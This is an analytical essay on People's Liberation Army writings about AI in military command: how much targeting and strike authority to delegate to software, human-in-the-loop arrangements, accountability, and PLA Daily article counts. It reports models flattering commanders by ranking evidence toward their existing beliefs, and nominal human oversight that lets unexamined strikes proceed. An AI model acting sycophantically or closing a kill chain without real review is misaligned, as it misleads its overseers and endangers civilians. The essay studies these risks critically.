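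Sheng and colleagues also argue that orders passed down a chain of headquarters are too slow, so commanders should do more of their work beforehand by setting rules of engagement, limits of authority and ways of coordinating. Commanders would use these rules to delegate decisions to a mass of machine "micro decision centres" (微决策中心), which sense, judge, decide and act by themselves. This is nearly the reverse of the centralization that Mayer saw in the 2020 textbook, although senior officers would still hold considerable power if they wrote every rule.

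Sheng and colleagues also want tests of a system's stability before use, decisions that people can trace afterwards, and points in the decision chain where a person reviews the result. They say a system should pass a case to a human when its confidence is low. They insist that more autonomous systems need more rules and supervision, so the final, autonomous stage is not simply "unmanned". This is hard to reconcile with people being out of the loop, unless they mean that people no longer take part in individual engagements but still supervise the force as a whole.

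The same essay also calls for the software to keep learning during the war, an "online evolution" (在线进化) meant to let a force adapt faster than its enemy. But a system that has learned from a month of fighting differs somewhat from the version that passed the test. Even if the rules stay the same, the software may change how it recognizes the targets they apply to.

### Gao and Chen's order dispatch

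In PLA Daily on 23 January 2025, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defence brigade in the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, applied similar ideas to targeting. They called their method "order dispatch" (订单派单), using the language of Chinese delivery and ride-hailing apps. A ride-hailing company sends a suitable car to each request as it arrives, rather than assigning drivers to streets in advance. Gao and Chen's method matches weapons to targets in the same way.

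Wang and colleagues describe strikes in which no one fixes the strike platform beforehand and a list of targets goes out in real time. A "decision-support system" (辅助决策系统) then compares the available weapons and the damage each would probably do. It assigns the strikes "autonomously" (自主), links forces on land, at sea, in the air or elsewhere, and "autonomously" closes the kill chain. The system therefore allocates the weapons itself, although its name suggests that it only supports decisions.

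The sentence omits the subject of the verb "issue", as Chinese grammar permits, so the target list could come from an intelligence officer, a commander or another program. It also does not mention approval or a way to stop a strike. The table shows what each kind of human control would mean at each step. An army could combine these kinds of control, for instance by having an officer approve the list and leaving the rest to software.

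| Step | Gao and Chen | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the target | Someone or something issues the list; unstated who | An officer approves each entry | Software adds entries; an officer can remove them | Software adds whatever fits its rules |
| Assign the weapon | The system does so "autonomously" | An officer approves each pairing of weapon and target | Software makes the pairing; an officer can change it | Software makes the pairing with no review |
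| Approve the strike | Unstated | An officer authorizes each strike | The strike goes ahead unless an officer stops it | The strike goes ahead with no one involved |
| Abort the strike | Unstated | An officer withholds approval or recalls the weapon, if it can still receive orders | An officer must notice the error and intervene in time | Only the software can call it off |

"Autonomously" closing the kill chain most naturally suggests a human on or out of the loop at the moment of attack. But Gao and Chen could also be describing a system that prepares the attack and then waits for an officer's order. Because the sentence allows both readings, foreign analysts who cite it as a plan for machines that kill on their own authority are inferring the third row of the table.

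Approving the strikes one at a time would create the same kind of queue as with the drone swarm. Suppose an officer supervises instead. The system has 30 targets ready at once, and each strike goes ahead after 20 seconds unless the officer objects. This removes the delay that worries PLA theorists, but only by skipping most of the checks. An officer who needs ten seconds to check a target has time for only two, and the other 28 strikes go ahead unexamined, even though a human is on the loop throughout.

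Wang and colleagues, who are American, give their own assessment of the software rather than Gao and Chen's. They judge that AI already suits finding and classifying targets, and that some targeting decisions are clear enough for existing systems. But many tactical decisions need an understanding of physical causes, ethics and risk that they think the systems of late 2025 lacked. An army that relied too heavily on such software to approve strikes might give its enemy a new weakness to exploit.

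### What "the commander decides" can mean

When PLA writers promise that the commander decides, or that "humans plan, AI executes", they may mean a decision made hours before a weapon fires. For example, at six in the morning a commander might approve a plan to destroy the air defence radars in one district, with a rule against firing within 500 metres of a hospital. The target list holds 40 radars. By noon, sensors might have found 20 more, and the software added them to the list, matched them with missiles and fired under the morning's approval.

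The commander decided to attack radars, chose the district and set the limit. That is a substantial part of the decision, and commanders gave such general orders long before AI. But in the past a gunner or pilot usually made the final judgement about each target. Here no one decided to attack any particular one of the 20 new radars, or checked whether one of them was a weather radar at a civilian airport.

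Lim found that PLA writers usually describe autonomy as bounded, with commanders delegating within limits and keeping the authority to intervene. The commander in this example has that authority but no reason to use it without knowing about the airport. The safeguard that Sheng and colleagues propose would help if the software gave its identification of the weather radar a low confidence rating and passed the case to a person. If it gave a wrong identification a high rating, the missile would be launched without that review.

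## Why do other PLA writers insist that the commander must decide, and which view is gaining ground?

Some PLA writers who defend the commander's authority treat human control as permanent, while others expect it to last only until machines improve. Some want a person to approve every strike, and others would accept human approval of the plan. They variously argue that machines cannot be held responsible for what they do, that machines make mistakes, or that the Party must command the army. A writer's reason determines what would change their mind. Better software would reduce a worry about mistakes, but it would not make anyone responsible for a machine's actions.

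### Who answers for a mistake?

The New Year's Eve 2024 essay in PLA Daily cites both accountability and machine error as reasons for commanders to decide. Its formula is "humans plan and AI executes", which The Star describes as machines analysing data and suggesting actions while commanders make the final decisions. The essay argues that AI lacks self-awareness and cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them. It adds that commanders can improvise when they spot a weakness in the enemy, whereas software stays within the limits of its algorithms.

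As the radar example showed, a commander can satisfy this formula by approving only a general plan. The essay is stricter when it claims that even autonomous missile defences typically rely on an operator for the final decision. But that describes usual practice, and it concerns the weapons for which speed is the strongest argument for autonomy. Yuan and colleagues, writing in the same newspaper, would let the command systems for such weapons act by themselves.

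Liu Kui comes from the Nanjing Army Command College, where Chen Hanghui predicted the battlefield singularity. In a 2024 article, Liu and a co-author, Qin, argued that AI models cannot take responsibility for actions. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, they concluded that users must ask the right questions, understand what the models cannot do and set up clear accountability mechanisms. They were arguing for training and procedure more than for a ban on delegation. An army could meet their conditions by naming, before a swarm takes off, the officer who is accountable for everything it does.

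The argument from accountability thus shows that someone must answer for a strike, but not that someone must decide on it. Commanders already answer for subordinates whose actions they never saw, and they could answer for software in the same way. But if an officer could not have foreseen what the software would do, punishing that officer would be arbitrary and would prevent nothing. So the argument is strongest against unpredictable systems, and how unpredictable a system is depends partly on how it fails.

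### Hallucinations, cocoons and flattery

Wang and colleagues collected Chinese warnings about such failures. Many researchers worry about hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. Yuan and Zhao warned in 2024 of "information cocoons", in which the software keeps showing a commander what fits the patterns it has already found, so the commander misses intelligence or options outside them. Others fear errors that no human would make, which users overlook because they are hard to imagine. Zeng and Li, who expected AI to change the fog of war rather than clear it, pointed out that an enemy could feed the system fake signals, maps and videos.

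A November 2026 PLA Daily essay on uncertainty in command concedes that AI has made the battlefield much more "transparent". But it argues that the uncertainty has moved into every link of the chain of command, where it is harder to see.

In June 2026 the newspaper warned about "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The article attributed this to how developers train the models and to feedback from users. It called the problem a "severe threat" to an army that increasingly relies on automated systems, according to Liu Zhen's South China Morning Post report, *China's military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. A sycophantic model may endorse a blatant error, distort an assessment to support a choice the user has already made, or ignore the alternatives. The article predicted that this would lead to more miscalculation, losses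 and collateral damage.

This warning is a problem for the slogan that machines advise and commanders decide. Suppose a general wrongly believes that the enemy will land in the north, and the system detects this belief and ranks the evidence for a northern landing first. The general still makes the final decision, as the New Year's Eve essay requires, but is now more confident in the mistake. Leaving the final decision to a person protects against errors that the person can notice, but does little when the machine repeats the person's own mistake. To catch that kind of error, the general would need a staff officer or a second system with the job of disagreeing.

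### The argument PLA writers seldom print

The Party has its own reason to want human commanders. It controls the army through people whom it can instruct, promote and dismiss, and it cannot control an algorithm in the same way. Yet PLA writers rarely give this reason when they argue that the commander must decide. Lim searched eight and a half years of PLA Daily and found that operational language about commanders and battlefields was well over 20 times as common as language about Party control.

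Wang and colleagues likewise found no journal articles devoted to making military AI "politically reliable". Other Chinese authorities addressed the issue in the same period with rules on AI-generated content, some of which penalize output that defames the PLA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA assumes any AI it uses will be politically sound.

Lim cautions against reading too much into the ratio, because the PLA does not separate professional duty from Party control. An officer who writes that only a commander can bear the responsibility of war may also be protecting the officer corps from algorithms or political interference. The count measures the writers' choice of words, not their motives. Party command could also be a reason to favour machines, given Kania's point about distrustful leaders.

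### Does speed overtake these objections?

Supporters of machine decisions can accept all of this and still reply that an army that waits for its commander will lose. An article in PLA Daily on 18 May 2021 put the length of the OODA loop at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, it said, drones that both found and struck their targets had made the cycle almost instantaneous. The article concluded that decisions based on a commander's experience alone now look "obtuse and sluggish" (愚钝迟缓).

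The series is weaker evidence than it appears. The figures probably measure the time from finding a target to hitting it. The time a general needs to decide where to attack did not shrink from three days to nothing. The last figure also does not depend on machine decisions. Human operators on the ground flew Azerbaijan's Bayraktar drones in 2020, and the time fell because each drone carried both the camera and the missile.

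Most defenders of the commander do not directly answer the argument from speed. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, writing in PLA Daily on 24 November 2026, come closer than most. They propose that "the human brain judges quality, the machine measures quantity" (人脑定性、机器定量). Under this division, algorithms sort the data in seconds or milliseconds, which frees people for strategic judgement, weighing values and creative thought. They also argue that commanders should stop looking for the best plan and take one that is good enough in the time available.

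That would save time in analysis, but the choice between options would also come sooner. Zhang and Meng also want soldiers, drones and reconnaissance posts to assess threats without waiting for instructions, so that the force can still understand the battle if the enemy destroys a command post. They describe perception and judgement and do not give the surviving drones permission to fire, although the commander may have been lost with the command post.

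A PLA Daily article of 7 May 2020 gave a better reply to the argument from speed. It accepted that human supervision might weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions, but treated this as a danger. When AI speeds up one side's decisions, its opponent has less time to react and more reason to strike first, and a misjudgement by an automated system at the strategic level could be catastrophic. The article called this a "prisoner's dilemma" (囚徒困境), because no great power dares to fall behind and so each adopts systems that it knows to be unreliable. On this account, each army is right that it needs faster decisions, but the result is ruinous for all of them. One country's promise to keep its commanders in charge is therefore fragile unless its rivals make the same promise.

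The newest essays have not settled the matter, and PLA Daily's editors evidently see no need to choose between urging speed and defending the commander's role. In October 2026 the paper published an essay on grasping the moment for military intelligentization. It opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies use a technical advance, it changes how they fight almost by force, and often against their commanders' will. Engels was writing about methods of fighting, not about who gives the orders, but the quotation reflects poorly on commanders who resist. On 25 November Zhang Xicheng warned that a military that fell even slightly behind in these fields would hardly get another chance to overtake its rivals. About a week later, a PLA Daily essay on how commanders should meet the challenge of algorithms repeated that human wisdom is irreplaceable in decisions about war and that people bear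 the ultimate responsibility.

### A lasting principle or a stage?

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's army, found both positions in the military theory articles that PLA Daily published in 2023. Some writers forecast three phases, in which AI first improves the commander's decisions, then drafts whole operational plans, and finally dominates decisions on the battlefield. One argument for the last phase was that language models already outscored most people in law and biology examinations, so they might well surpass most commanders, and after that only another AI could defeat them.

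Other articles insisted that humans would always be the decisive factor in war. According to Takagi, they reasoned that AI can approach human intelligence but cannot surpass it until the "technological singularity" arrives. This reasoning supports human control only until AI passes that limit, so it does not justify the word "always". The position is close to Hu and Sun's phases, with the final one postponed. Only the argument from accountability makes human control permanent, because a machine cannot stand trial even if it outperforms every general.

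Bresnick (2024) read more widely for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and found widespread distrust of AI among Chinese defence experts. The table compares that study with Takagi's and the later RAND survey.

| Survey | Sample | Period | Findings on control and escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles on military AI, 59 of them studied closely | 2020 to 2022 | Many authors distrust AI systems and fear escalation, civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces |
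| Takagi | About 370 PLA Daily theory articles, 132 of them on AI | 2023 | Many articles raise dangers such as loss of control, unintended first strikes and escalation |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 journals, with press reports and officers' statements | January 2024 to July 2025 | Much on poor data, hacking and faulty advice; little on uncontrolled AI or escalation |

Bresnick's sample and RAND's differ too much to show that PLA writers stopped worrying about escalation after 2023. Bresnick chose his 59 articles because they discussed obstacles to military AI, so worries were bound to be common in them, and PLA authors wrote only 20 of the 59. Many of the articles in the RAND survey are engineering papers on tracking ships, recognizing radar jamming and other subjects that give a writer no reason to discuss how wars start. Politics may also account for some of the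 difference. Bresnick warned that as the Chinese system tightens, censorship and self-censorship could skew what gets published.

Some warnings about escalation did appear in the RAND period. Rong and Hu first warned in January 2025 that artificial general intelligence would reward a first strike. Wang and colleagues themselves quote Pei, Shi and Huo of the National University of Defense Technology, who wrote in 2024 that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military intervention by "an individual hegemonic country", plainly the United States. Writers who are not allowed to criticize Chinese plans can still describe escalation as something Americans would cause.

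### Counting the commander

Lim has the only long-run figures on how PLA Daily treats the commander's role. He collected more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. Articles that explicitly gave the human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations, or final responsibility for them, rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513.

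The commander's share of AI coverage therefore grew from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Most of the 3.4-fold rise comes from the newspaper's growing interest in AI generally. It is fairer to compare only articles that link AI to command, since an article on drone maintenance has no reason to discuss who decides. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the commander's share of them barely rose. Lim is right that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the insistence on human authority. But the figures do not show that this insistence is winning, because Lim did not count forecasts of machine command in the same way.

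Lim found the articles by searching for combinations of keywords, including "human-in-the-loop" and "the commander decides", and no person or program judged each article. An article could therefore add to the total while arguing that armies will outgrow the human in the loop, as one did in 2022. Sheng and colleagues' essay of November 2026 came too late for the count, but it illustrates the difficulty because they call people the "final arbiters" and also expect that people may leave the loop. The method also gives a passing phrase the same weight as a long argument.

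Censorship is another problem, because PLA Daily publishes nothing without institutional authorization. The 153 articles are therefore not independent opinions, and a few editors could produce such a rise by commissioning more articles like them. Lim accepts this and treats the count as evidence of the institution's public commitment, not of what officers believe. The evidence for that commitment is good. The newspaper has repeated the position for eight years without withdrawing it, and China's defence ministry says the same abroad.

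### What the PLA builds and buys

In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College had built an AI "commander" that held supreme command in computer wargames, and had confined it to the laboratory. This fits the view that a human commander must decide, since the machine may command only in simulations. But the project also shows that PLA researchers want to know how well a machine would command.

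Bresnick and two other Americans, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, inferred a more practical motive from thousands of the PLA's procurement requests, in an article that Foreign Affairs published in March 2026. By Lim's account, they found that the PLA was prototyping AI for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. They concluded that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps, though the requests themselves are evidence only of what the PLA wants to buy.

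The PLA's criticism of its own officers makes the inference plausible. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Wang and colleagues expect that the PLA's use of advanced AI to address such shortcomings will be worth watching.

Lim objects that PLA Daily gives almost no support to substituting AI for commanders. Since the early years of the AI boom, the newspaper has insisted that the commander decides, with AI assisting. Lim argues that if Xi is replacing weak commanders with software, he is doing so against the military's stated position, and that this is a reason to doubt it will work.

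The objection holds against a plan to give machines formal authority, but it is weaker against decision-support software, which can replace a commander's judgment while leaving that authority in place. An inexperienced brigade commander who receives three finished plans and signs the one the system ranks first keeps all the authority that PLA Daily demands, even though most of the judgment came from the software. The procurement records and the newspaper can therefore both be accurate.

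Xi's purges have made the question more pressing, because the PLA is running out of the experienced commanders it insists are irreplaceable. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. That left only one of the six men Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022, Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

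Lim adds that the purges may degrade military AI. An officer who has watched superiors disappear has reason to exaggerate a unit's readiness, and a planning system trained on such reports will learn the exaggeration. In PLA Daily, the number of articles linking AI to the quality of its data rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and the term "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. But none of the articles connects fear within the ranks to bad data for military AI. Lim cannot tell whether the writers have missed the connection or are afraid to print it.

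The purges could weaken the software meant to support a commander's judgement, because systems that plan operations or advise commanders depend on reports that people write. Software that finds and tracks targets could remain largely intact because it depends mainly on sensors.
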